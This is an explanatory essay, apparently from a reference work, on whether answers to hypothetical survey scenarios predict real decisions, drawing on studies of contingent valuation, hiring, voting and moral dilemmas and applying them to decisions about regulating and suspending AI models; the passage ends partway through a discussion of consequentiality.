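# Do hypothetical scenarios predict real decisions about AI?

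## What it means for a hypothetical answer to predict a real decision

A hypothetical scenario is a short account of an imagined situation, which researchers give to people to ask what they would think or do in it. Economists use scenarios to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, sociologists to study discrimination, and political scientists to learn how voters and officials weigh one policy against another. Researchers and governments now also use them to study artificial intelligence (AI), asking citizens which rules they would prefer, professionals whether they would follow a machine's advice, and officials how they would respond to an accident. Many of those who run or commission such studies want to know what people will do when the situation arises, not only what opinions they hold, and researchers have long disagreed about how well the answers predict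 this.

### An invented survey

In an invented example, a researcher surveys officials in ministries that oversee technology. Each official reads that an AI company's model shut down a large bank's payments for a day. Half of the officials, picked at random, read that the company reported the incident itself, and the other half read that a journalist uncovered it. The researcher then asks them all whether they would suspend the model. Of those who read about the journalist, 70% say they would, compared with 55% of those who read that the company reported it.

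This is a vignette experiment, a survey in which people read randomly varied versions of a short imagined situation and say what they would think or do. Because chance decides who reads which version, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the researcher can attribute the 15-point difference, apart from sampling error, to who reported the incident.

A conjoint experiment is a vignette experiment that varies many attributes at once to measure the effect of each. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), enforcer (governments or technology firms) and reach (national or international). Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first,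 a gap roughly four times as large as those for the other two attributes.

A reader might use the survey of officials to predict any of four things. The first is the level, the share of officials who would suspend the model. The second is the effect, the amount by which self-reporting changes that share. The third is the ranking of the options, if the officials also judged other responses and, for example, 50% would fine the company and 35% would demand a written explanation. The fourth is the collective outcome, whether a government actually suspends the model. The survey can predict one of these well and another poorly.

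### Level and effect

Suppose that the officials later face real incidents of this kind, and 40% favour suspension when a journalist uncovers the incident, compared with 25% when the company comes forward. The survey's prediction of the level of support was badly wrong, but its prediction of the effect of self-reporting, a 15-point drop in support, was exactly right.

Economists call the survey answers stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose, and the later decisions revealed preferences, meaning what people choose when the choice has consequences. The gap between the two is hypothetical bias, here 30 points. Write *s* for the share in the survey, *r* for the share in reality and *b* for the bias, so that *s* = *r* + *b* in each version of the story. Subtracting one version from the other gives

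effect in the survey = real effect + (*b* with self-reporting − *b* without it).

A survey gets the level right only if its answers are unbiased. It can still get the effect right if the bias is the same in both versions, since it then cancels. That condition is easier to meet, but it can fail. For example, officials may like to think of themselves as people who reward honesty, while in a real crisis fear of blame might lead 40% to favour suspension whoever reported the incident. The bias would then be 30 points in one version and 15 in the other, and the survey would show an effect that doesn't exist in real decisions. The real level also limits the real effect. If only 10% of officials would really suspend the model after a journalist's story, self-reporting cannot lower that share by 15 points.

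A Swiss study shows that a survey can misestimate how often people make a decision and still estimate fairly accurately how different factors affect it. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by secret ballot, and each voter received a leaflet describing the applicant. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens of those municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the same attributes. The best of their survey designs implied that voters would reject about 21% of the actual applicants, but voters had rejected 37%. Yet the estimated effects of the attributes were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average, and the survey reproduced almost exactly the large disadvantage that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia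 had faced. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021), a review of several dozen comparisons in applied economics, found a similar pattern in many of them. Respondents misstated how much they would pay in total, or whether they would buy at all, but not the rate at which they traded one attribute against another.

A survey can also get the overall rate of a decision nearly right but miss what influences it. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. Employers invited 59% of applicants in the survey and 54% in reality. (The survey included less qualified applicants, whom the researchers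 had left out of the real mailing, so the two rates look slightly closer than they would for comparable applicants.) A Turkish name reduced an applicant's chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in reality but made no difference in the survey.

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) presents theory and evidence that conjoint experiments can also inflate effects, and that the direction of an effect or the relative importance of two attributes can differ from the real world. This might happen with the officials, because an official with forty pages of briefing to read by the evening may well overlook the phrase "reported by the company", which would be hard to miss in one row of a short table.

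### The ranking of options

Hypothetical answers can be quite biased and still rank options correctly. If hypothetical support is 70% for suspension, 50% for a fine and 35% for a written demand, and real support is 40%, 30% and 20%, the answers overstate support for all three options but put them in the right order. The order changes only if people misjudge some options much more than others. For instance, if people find it easier to choose a harsh penalty when the case is hypothetical, real support for suspension might be only 25% while support for a fine is 45%.

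In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, participants bid money in choices about foods, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes for real. Across the foods, the average hypothetical and real bids had a correlation of 0.91, so both kinds of bids ranked the foods in much the same order. The real bids were about 18% higher, which shows that people do not always overstate what they would pay.

### From officials to governments

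Even if the survey were right about every official, it would not be enough to predict what the government will do, because that depends on who decides and by what rule. If each of five committee members independently has a 70% chance of favouring suspension, the committee suspends the model 84% of the time under majority rule and 17% of the time if the vote must be unanimous. When the company has reported the incident itself and each member's chance is 55%, the figures fall to 59% and 5%. The 15-point effect on individuals becomes larger under majority rule and smaller under unanimity. Real committees are harder to predict, since members persuade one another and defer to the chair, and a single minister with a veto makes the other four members nearly irrelevant.

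Joint decisions are common outside government too. Of the recruiters Forster and Neugebauer surveyed, 78% chose candidates with colleagues, but each answered the survey alone.

Public opinion on AI regulation can be a poor guide to the policy a government adopts. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation by firms, while the US government's approach stressed innovation and left more to the market. They describe this as a misalignment between citizens and policy. A forecaster who had predicted American policy from the survey answers would have been wrong, though this does not show that the respondents misreported their preferences.

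### Bias and external validity

Researchers disagree about what hypothetical bias is. Haghani and colleagues collected some thirty definitions from the literature and found that many covered only money, or only overstatement. Their own definition covers a deviation in any measure, in either direction, that arises because researchers gathered the choices in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. Realism is a matter of degree. For a study of drivers' routes, they describe settings that range from an online questionnaire, through a simulator with real tolls and assigned trips, to records of journeys by drivers who didn't know they were being observed. Most tests of hypothetical bias compare settings only one step apart, and just seven of those in the review used natural behaviour as the benchmark. The significance of a finding of little bias therefore depends heavily on what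 the answers were compared with.

Hypothetical bias is one part of the wider question of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. *Elements of External Validity*, by Egami and Hartman, divides that question into four: whether the result carries over to other populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The survey of officials could fail on any of them. The officials who answer may not be the ones who would decide. A sentence about self-reporting conveys less than a phone call from an apologetic chief executive. Ticking "suspend" on a survey is different from signing an order. Officials might also answer the survey on a quiet afternoon but have to make the real decision the morning after banks stop making payments.

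### Why researchers ask about imagined situations

Many of the most important decisions about AI are rare or secret, or have not yet arisen. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, similarly argue that games let scholars of international politics study rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. Scenarios also give researchers control. Lundgren and Tallberg used invented proposals so that they could vary the features precisely and keep respondents from thinking of particular laws.

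Hypothetical answers about AI are hard to check because real decisions about it are still scarce. As Haghani and colleagues point out, a choice experiment about something that does not yet exist has no revealed preferences to compare its results with. Validation studies therefore mostly cover shopping, commuting, hiring and voting, and anyone who applies their findings to AI has to judge how similar the decisions are.

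### How a real decision differs from an imagined one

The most obvious difference is the stakes. An official who suspends a real model may cut off hospitals and firms that depend on it, and one who leaves it running may have to answer for the next incident, while someone answering a hypothetical question risks nothing. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers £20 to keep or spend on sparing a stranger painful electric shocks. Those who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, while those who only read about the situation said they would keep £1.53. The groups were small, and the real task ran over twenty rounds while the written one asked a single question, so the stakes may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers added more context to the imagined version, the answers moved closer to the real behaviour.

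People also have to follow through on real decisions. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarians how willing they would be to donate their social media data to research. Nine months later, they made a real request to 769 of the same people, of whom 62% consented and 21% handed over the data. An order to suspend an AI model likewise has to get through drafting, legal review and the company's initial objections.

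People face different kinds of time pressure in hypothetical and real decisions. The German recruiters spent about 31 seconds on each imagined applicant. An official in a crisis may have several days, but with little sleep and constant interruption, and psychologists have found that calm people are poor at predicting what they will do when agitated. Survey respondents are also less accountable, since they will not have to defend their answers in parliament or in court, though they may still want to look good to the researcher.

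Real decisions also depend on what other parties do. In the vignette, the company has either reported the incident or failed to, and it does nothing more. A real company can withdraw the model on its own, offer a fix, threaten to sue or warn that a foreign rival will take its customers, and each move changes the choice the official faces.

The legal options may also differ from those in the questionnaire. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of the AI company Anthropic's models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the restriction to cybersecurity concerns. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it would have to disable the models for all its customers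 to comply, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. If a survey had asked officials only whether they would suspend a model, neither yes nor no would have described an order that restricted some users but shut out everyone.

Readers of a vignette know what happened. The officials in the invented survey, for example, know that the model caused the incident. In the first days of a real incident, they might have only a company statement, a rumour and conflicting accounts from two agencies. Some of them would wait for better information, which the questionnaire did not offer as an answer.

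Researchers draw three conclusions from these differences. Some think hypothetical answers mislead, because people with nothing at stake cannot reliably say what they would do. Others think answers to well-designed questions, from the right people, match real choices closely enough to be useful, especially for predicting effects. Advocates of wargames and role play think people's choices don't reveal much about what they would really do unless they act out the situation against others who respond to their moves.

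## The case that hypothetical answers mislead

Sceptics argue that answering a hypothetical question differs from making a decision, so the answer is weak evidence of what a person would do. Their argument developed in economics, during a dispute over how much an oil company owed for a polluted coastline. Researchers have since found gaps between hypothetical answers and real choices in voting, hiring and moral dilemmas.

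### Putting a price on an oil spill

Some of the harm from an oil spill is easy to price. If the oil kills fish, a court can multiply the lost catch by the market price, and if it keeps tourists away, the court can compare the motels' revenue with that of a normal season. But people who will never visit the coast may also value keeping it clean. Economists call this passive-use value. Nobody buys or sells it, so it can't be calculated from purchases. In 1989 a US appeals court upheld rules that let public authorities claim for such losses, provided they could measure them reliably.

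Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes how researchers build such a survey. Respondents read or hear about a government programme that would make future oil spills less likely, and about the damage it would prevent. Researchers then ask for the most each respondent would pay, offer a price and change it according to the answer, or describe a referendum, state what each household would owe if the measure passed, and ask for a yes or a no. They estimate an average and multiply it by the number of households. With the panel's round figure of 100 million American households, an average of $30 gives a total of $3 billion.

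These surveys ask about a future spill, but the court has to value a past one. In principle, the right measure is the smallest compensation people would accept for the damage already done. Researchers feared respondents would name unrealistically high sums, so they asked about prevention instead.

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study of the damage. According to Carson (2012), an economist who worked on it, the researchers estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Exxon saw the results, and the parties settled for roughly that amount without a long court case, though this doesn't prove that the survey determined the settlement. A rival estimate, which counted only direct economic losses, was $4 million. Nearly all of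 the difference between the two estimates rested on answers to a hypothetical question.

Both sides had paid for research. Exxon sponsored a volume of critical studies, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a later paper on the dispute, lists several prominent critics who testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They testified before a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was responsible for the new rules on damage claims, had appointed the panel to consider whether contingent valuation was reliable. The panel did not reject the method and drew up guidelines for surveys that might inform damage claims, but its members found several of the critics' objections compelling.

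### The objections

The most direct objection was that people said they would pay more than they did pay. Nobody can check a passive-use value against a market, but researchers can create an artificial opportunity to pay and compare. In a Norwegian study that Arrow and colleagues reviewed, people said they would pay significantly more for membership of an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance to join. In Montana, researchers asked one sample whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and invited a similar sample to give it immediately. More people said they would give than gave, but the amount per person was much the same in both groups of givers.

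Some of the critics reanalyzed a survey about strawberries, an ordinary market good, and showed that even there hypothetical answers overestimated the quantity people would buy, sometimes by as much as 50%. The panel noted that the original survey had been fairly casual, and thought it would go too far to conclude that the answers held no information about demand.

Since such checks were few, the critics also looked for inconsistencies among the answers. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some respondents read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average, respondents said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. People may well care less about each additional bird, so 200,000 birds need not be worth a hundred times as much as 2,000, but it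 is much harder to explain why the first 2,000 would be worth a substantial sum and the next 198,000 nothing.

Defenders of contingent valuation pointed out that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought both shares too small to distinguish. The panel accepted this possibility but still thought the result raised serious questions about whether the answers were rational.

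Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, focus on whether people's answers are consistent. They use the term "embedding effect" for similar answers to questions that, according to economic theory, should produce different ones. They consider the adding-up test the most important check. Suppose one group would pay $20 to clean lake A, and a second group, told that lake A will be clean anyway, would pay $15 to clean lake B. A third group, asked about both lakes at once, should then offer about $35. If it offers $20, the answers do not reflect consistent preferences, and a court that added up separate surveys would reach a different total from one that relied on a single survey of both lakes.

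Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. Defenders replied that those surveys were poor, and some later ran their own tests, including Carson, Hanemann and colleagues in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* Diamond and Hausman did not expect better questionnaires to help, because they thought respondents lacked the preferences the surveys were meant to measure.

This objection is more radical than overstatement. Researchers can correct a biased answer if they know how far it is from the person's true value, but someone who has never thought about birds in oil ponds may not have a true value. They may simply enjoy supporting a good cause, a feeling economists call warm glow, which need not increase with the number of birds. Many people who answer questions about AI may be in a similar position, since few had a view on, say, the licensing of AI models before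 a researcher asked.

The panel also worried that respondents overlook other demands on their money. Each survey presents one problem, and a household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one oil spill. If interviewers also asked about polluted groundwater, hazy skies and every other spill, the offers could add up to much of the household's income or even exceed it. Few surveys at the time convincingly reminded people that paying would mean giving up something else.

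### Measuring the gap

Economists often express hypothetical bias as a calibration factor, the mean hypothetical payment divided by the mean real payment. A factor of 1 means no bias, and a factor above 1 means people overstated what they would pay.

In an invented example that resembles the Montana study, 100 people answer a hypothetical question, and 40 say they would give money to a wildlife charity. They offer $25 each on average, so the mean for the whole group is $10. Of another 100 people who can really give, 16 do, also averaging $25 each, so the mean is $4. The hypothetical mean is larger by a factor of 2.5, and the whole gap comes from people who said yes but would not have paid.

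If the factor were the same for every question, researchers could divide it out. With a factor of 2.5, hypothetical means of $10 and $5 for two charities would become $4 and $2. The order and ratio of the two means would be right even before the correction, but the difference would shrink from $5 to $2. The correction depends on how stable the factor is. Several teams have investigated this through meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

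In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and real values, and kept 28, with 83 comparisons. They excluded studies that used different methods for the two values, such as an open question for one and an auction for the other, because the change of method could alter the answers. They also excluded questions about how much compensation people would accept. Half of the ratios of hypothetical to real value lie between 0.85 and 1.50, but the largest is 25.08. The ten largest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54.

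Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies for *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a study from the Montreal research centre CIRANO. They kept comparisons that used different methods to measure the hypothetical and real values. The table gives the median and mean factors from both reviews.

| Review | Comparisons | Median factor | Mean factor |
|---|---|---|---|
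| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| Same review, surveys without a technique to reduce bias | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Same review, surveys with such a technique | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

Atozou and colleagues write that respondents overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two, while Murphy and colleagues emphasize a median of only 1.35. Most of this difference arises because the first figure is a mean and the second a median, and a few very large factors raise the mean but barely move the median. The two studies' medians are close. The CIRANO mean may be lower because more than a third of its comparisons came from surveys that tried to reduce the bias, for example by warning respondents about it.

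Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed more than 500 published and unpublished articles and analysed 131 studies, mainly to learn what makes the bias larger or smaller. They found that, contrary to a common belief, auctions do little to reduce it compared with conventional methods such as a referendum question. Reviews have reached different conclusions about whether the bias is smaller for private goods than for public ones. According to Atozou and colleagues, three meta-analyses found that it is, one found more bias for private goods, and one found no clear difference.

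Atozou and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to the choice of statistical model, to extreme values, and to many comparisons coming from the same few studies. Repeated comparisons from the same study can also change the headline figures. When Murphy and colleagues averaged similar comparisons within each study, leaving 45 comparisons, the median rose from 1.35 to 1.50 and the mean from 2.60 to 3.26.

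A median ratio of 1.35 is modest. If people say they would pay $27 and then pay $20, their answers are still useful, and Murphy and colleagues concluded that hypothetical bias may be a smaller problem than economists often think. Sceptics can reply that a researcher with a new question doesn't know whether it will be an ordinary case or an extreme one. Murphy and colleagues looked for a systematic pattern in the extreme cases and found none.

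The factor also seems to grow with the sum at stake. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, it is 1.84 when people say they would pay $7.18 and 2.59 when they say $26.55. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the hypothetical payment is the factor's numerator, so a sample that names a high figure by chance also has a high factor. Still, half of the hypothetical values in the data were no higher than $7.18, so applying the results to an oil spill, or to a decision that could cost a government or a company billions, requires a long extrapolation.

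The meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues excluded 13 studies that reported only the share of people who said yes, which is how surveys of voters and officials usually report their results. People may not overstate their support for a measure by as much as they overstate what they would pay. But if the same factor of 1.35 applied, a 60% majority in a survey would correspond to 44% support in reality.

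### Voters and corrupt politicians

Most questions about AI policy are not about what the respondent would pay, so the sceptics' case has limited relevance unless it also holds for other decisions. And hypothetical answers might mislead only about how often people make a choice, not about what affects it. The Swiss survey on citizenship applications, for instance, underestimated how often voters rejected applicants but came close on the effects of the applicants' attributes. However, research on corruption shows that a survey can also badly overestimate an effect.

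*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined results from two kinds of experiment on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In survey experiments, some respondents read that a candidate was corrupt, and all of them said how they would vote. In field experiments, researchers told randomly chosen groups of real voters about corruption before a real election, for example by text message, and then compared how the groups voted. The information lowered corrupt candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in the survey experiments and by about zero in the field experiments.

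Incerti thinks the survey figure is too high for two reasons. Condemning corruption is the socially acceptable answer, and giving that answer in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. A real voter who abandons a corrupt candidate may have to support a party whose policies they oppose, or lose a representative who brings money to the district. Conjoint experiments can include some of these trade-offs. Incerti suggests that researchers using them look at how respondents judge realistic combinations of characteristics, and put less weight on the separate effect of corruption.

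The field experiments may also be wrong. If news of corruption cost a candidate 32 points among voters who took it in, but only one voter in ten read the leaflet, the average loss across everyone who was sent one would be 3.2 points, which a researcher could easily fail to distinguish from zero. Voters may also have already known about the corruption, or may distrust whoever sent the leaflet. Incerti also suggests that weak treatments and voters who never receive them may partly explain the small effects in the field.

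Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, similarly found no evidence overall that information campaigns change how people vote. They ran six coordinated field experiments and specified the joint analysis in advance, so the field result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the experiments tested campaigns, and some voters in any campaign miss the message.

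The better figure to use depends on the forecast. For a charity that plans to hand out leaflets, the field experiments are better evidence. If a scandal leads the news for a month, most voters will hear of it and the loss could be well above zero, though the survey's 32 points would still not account for what voters give up by switching. Similarly, everyone in a vignette experiment about AI learns that the company hid an accident, whereas in reality much of the public may never hear about it.

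### Recruiters who answered twice

In the corruption studies, the survey respondents and the real voters were different people in different countries, and the information reached them in different ways. Forster and Neugebauer avoided such differences in their German hiring study by surveying the same employers who had received their fictitious applications. They also put a version of the cover letter, CV and school certificate on one screen. Each recruiter rated eight applicants, then saw all eight together and chose whom to invite.

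Forster and Neugebauer half expected the survey to miss the real disadvantage of applicants with Turkish names, since discrimination is illegal and recruiters may not want to admit it. They thought the survey would do better on whether an applicant had started higher education and dropped out, which recruiters can discuss openly, but it did not. In reality, employers invited dropouts 2.8 points more often than applicants who had only finished school, a difference that could be due to chance. In the survey, employers invited dropouts 5 points less often, and the gap between the two results was too large to put down to chance.

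The researchers then tried to find respondents whose answers could be trusted. They looked separately at recruiters who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering, those who spent longest on each applicant, and those with the most favourable attitude to surveys. None of these groups showed the penalty for Turkish names. The match also did not improve when the researchers looked only at recruiters who decided alone, or only at those who found the invented applicants typical of their real ones.

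The comparison is unusually close but not perfect. Only 16% of the employers completed the survey. Employers in the survey compared a dropout with seven other applicants the researchers had designed, while those in the real mailing compared the dropout with applicants the researchers never saw. A recruiter might judge the same person differently against different competition. Forster and Neugebauer also speculate that surveys may be better at predicting decisions that take little time or money, such as whether to forward an email, than decisions about whom to interview.

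They nevertheless conclude that vignette experiments are unsuitable for studying hiring behaviour, and recommend them for studying how people form judgments and norms, which is what sociologists developed them for. But Forster and Neugebauer cite a review of 441 vignette experiments published between 1982 and 2018, in which 45% aimed to approximate real behaviour.

### Mice and moral dilemmas

Psychologists who study moral judgment often use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) created a real dilemma of this kind in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages, one with a single mouse and one with five, both connected to a machine that gives electric shocks. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five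 mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. Students were about twice as likely to refuse to harm the one mouse when the choice was hypothetical.

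All the students had earlier rated ten hypothetical dilemmas, which gave each a score for how acceptable they found it to harm one victim to save several. The score predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice, with the odds of pressing the button roughly doubling for each additional point (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real mice the odds ratio was 1.35, and the researchers could not distinguish it from 1, which would mean no relationship. They concluded that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour.

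This second finding is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two odds ratios is smaller than its margin of error, so the data do not show that the score predicted real choices any worse than imagined ones. Evans (2019) also examined this finding in a commentary. In the real decision, students whose scores showed more willingness to sacrifice one victim pressed the button sooner, doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable.

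The difference between 16% and 34% also needs some caution. The researchers filled the laboratory group first and gave the written version to the remaining students, so assignment was not random. On average, the laboratory students put the probability that the shocks were fake at 55%, which makes their choice a somewhat weaker test of a real decision. But only 12 of them were certain the shocks were fake, most felt very uncomfortable, and the results were similar without the doubters.

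Colman, Gold and Pulford noted in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that Bostyn and colleagues were not the first to make this comparison. Plunkett (2019) criticised details of the study but agreed with its most general conclusion, that research on hypothetical judgments cannot replace research on real decisions. That conclusion bears directly on AI. Bostyn and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose choices may be modelled on people's answers to trolley problems.

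The direction of the error varies between studies. People overstate what they would pay and how severely they would punish a corrupt politician. In the experiment with painful shocks to a stranger, they overstated how much money they would give up, but in the experiment with the mice, they understated their willingness to intervene. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge what they would do in situations they have never experienced, or may use hypothetical answers to display their virtue.

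Respondents' wish to look good could explain most of these results, but even the German recruiters least inclined to give flattering answers did not show the discrimination that employers had practised in the real mailing. Murphy and colleagues also complained that they had no theory of hypothetical bias to help them choose which causes to test. Without such a theory, a researcher who asks about an unfamiliar decision, such as whether to shut down an AI system that hospitals use, cannot be sure whether to adjust the answers up or down.

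## The case that well-designed questions track real choices

Many economists who use surveys accept that people often answer hypothetical questions badly, but deny that this makes surveys unreliable in general. They argue that people respond to incentives when they answer questions, as they do when they shop or vote, and that a question which may influence a real decision creates different incentives from one that cannot. They use the term consequentiality for respondents' belief that their answers may influence an outcome they care about. Carson and Groves set out the argument in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007) and extended it in a commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011).

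### Why the truth can be the best answer

Suppose a town surveys its residents about a programme to protect the water supply, which would cost every household *t* dollars in extra tax if adopted. One resident would pay at most *v* dollars for the programme. Adopting it would leave her better off by *v* − *t*, or worse off by *t* − *v* if *t* is larger than *v*.

She doesn't know what the town will do. Write *q* for the probability that it adopts the programme if she answers no, and *q* + *p* for the probability if she answers yes, so that *p* is the influence of her answer. Her expected gain is *q*(*v* − *t*) after a no and (*q* + *p*)(*v* − *t*) after a yes. Subtracting one from the other gives

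gain from answering yes instead of no = *p*(*v* − *t*).

If the tax is $20 and a respondent's yes raises the probability of adoption by one in a thousand, a yes is worth 1 cent to her when she values the programme at $30 and costs her 0.8 cents when she values it at $12. In both cases she does best by telling the truth. The same is true if her influence is one in a million, though the sums are a thousand times smaller. The incentive disappears only when her answer has no influence at all, because yes and no are then equally good for her whatever she thinks of the programme. Economic theory therefore makes no prediction about answers to a question that people know to be purely hypothetical.

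Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, list four conditions that together make the truth the best answer:

- Respondents care about the outcome.
- The authority can make them pay.
- The question is a single yes or no on a single proposal.
- More yes answers never make adoption less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

The authority can treat the result as advice and weigh other factors too. The respondent does not need to know exactly how the authority decides, as long as she believes that answering yes makes approval more likely.

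These conditions matter because people have reasons to misreport when one of them fails. If payment is voluntary, a resident who values a cause can make a fundraising campaign more likely by saying she would donate, then refuse when asked to pay, so surveys should overstate donations. But real donations should be lower than what people think the cause is worth, because some hope that others will pay for it. Carson and Groves therefore object to treating the gap between the two figures as survey error. Similarly, a shopper who might want a new product has reason to exaggerate her interest so that a firm will launch it, and to exaggerate her sensitivity to price once it is on sale.

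The proposal must also be the only one on offer. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, give the example of a school funding referendum. If voters reject the proposal, the school district may return with a smaller one. A voter who would like the smaller one best, but prefers the current proposal to no new money, may have reason to vote no.

Carson and Groves conclude that most tests of hypothetical bias are irrelevant. Many compare real payment with an explicitly hypothetical question, and they call such tests "completely useless" for judging consequential questions. Others involve donations or new products, where their theory predicts that people will exaggerate. They instead cite evidence that contingent valuation gives slightly lower figures on average than estimates based on behaviour, such as what people spend travelling to a park,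 and that polls shortly before elections and referendums predict the results well.

A sceptic might find this defence too convenient, since it sets aside much of the unfavourable evidence. A gain or loss of a fraction of a cent also gives people little reason to think hard, and motives the formula leaves out can easily outweigh it. If the resident who values the programme at $12 gets a warm glow worth 1 cent from supporting clean water, she will say yes, because the expected cost is only 0.8 cents. If her influence were one in ten, the expected cost would be 80 cents and she would say no. Chen and Schonger make a related point about moral choices. They argue that the probability that a choice counts should affect people who care about both outcomes and duty, but not people who care about only one of them.

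### Experiments that vary the influence of an answer

Carson and colleagues tested whether the size of *p* matters by recruiting visitors at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Each group voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game at which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. set a world record for consecutive appearances. In some groups a majority yes vote was certain to be binding, and in others the experimenter rolled a die to decide whether it was.

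When a winning vote was certain to be binding, 46% of participants voted yes. When the chance was 80%, 50% or 20%, the shares were 41%, 48% and 44%, with no trend. When it was zero, 60% voted yes. As the theory predicts, behaviour changed only when participants had no influence. However, most groups had about 50 people, which gives each share a margin of error of around 14 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even a 20% chance is far greater than the influence a respondent can expect to have on national policy. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014), a later version of the work, reaches the same conclusion and relaxes some of the theory's usual assumptions about how people treat risk.

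*Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab* (Vossler and Evans, 2009) came closer to a policy survey, in which officials consider the answers but also have views of their own. Vossler and Evans asked 256 students at the University of Tennessee to vote on paying for a classroom recycling container. In some sessions, the students' majority vote decided the outcome. In others, the experimenters cast a quarter or three quarters of the votes, or told students only that more yes votes would make the container more likely. In the rest, the vote was hypothetical.

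| Who decided | Students voting yes |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 34% |
| Students, with a quarter of votes from experimenters | 38% |
| Experimenters, taking the students' votes as advice | 42% |
| Students, with three quarters of votes from experimenters | 54% |
| Nobody (hypothetical vote) | 52% |

After adjusting for the cost each student faced and for differences between students, Vossler and Evans estimated that the typical student would pay about $2 in the first three settings and about $2.50 more in the other two. Where the experimenters held three quarters of the votes, 18 of the 48 students expected the experimenters to vote so heavily one way that the students could not change the result. The overstatement came mainly from these 18, which supports the theory, though the samples are small here too. When the votes were only advisory, the estimate was $0.71 higher than for the binding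 vote, with a margin of error of more than $3.

In Quebec, Vossler and colleagues asked 220 people to vote on twelve projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. Three groups knew that one project might go ahead and that they would then have to pay for it. A fourth group paid nothing but was told that the researchers would share the results with policymakers. This group's answers implied an average value of C$59.63 for a mid-sized project, about 30% more than the C$45.05 in the group with the clearest real payment rule.

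Vossler and colleagues also asked participants how far they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. When they dropped the 25 people in the unpaid group who answered "weakly" or less, they could no longer detect a difference between the remaining 30 and the people who really paid. With so few people left, this is weak evidence that the two groups valued the projects equally. Participants' beliefs also weren't randomly assigned, so those who expected the authorities to listen may have differed in other ways.

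In 2010, Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and the protection of its water supply. For *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality* (Vossler and Watson, 2013), researchers surveyed registered voters about the measure beforehand, when most respondents did not know that a vote was coming. According to preliminary figures in their presentation *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, 53.5% of voters approved the tax. In the survey, it was supported by 57.4% of respondents who thought the town would take the survey into account at least a little, and by 25.6% of those who thought it would not.

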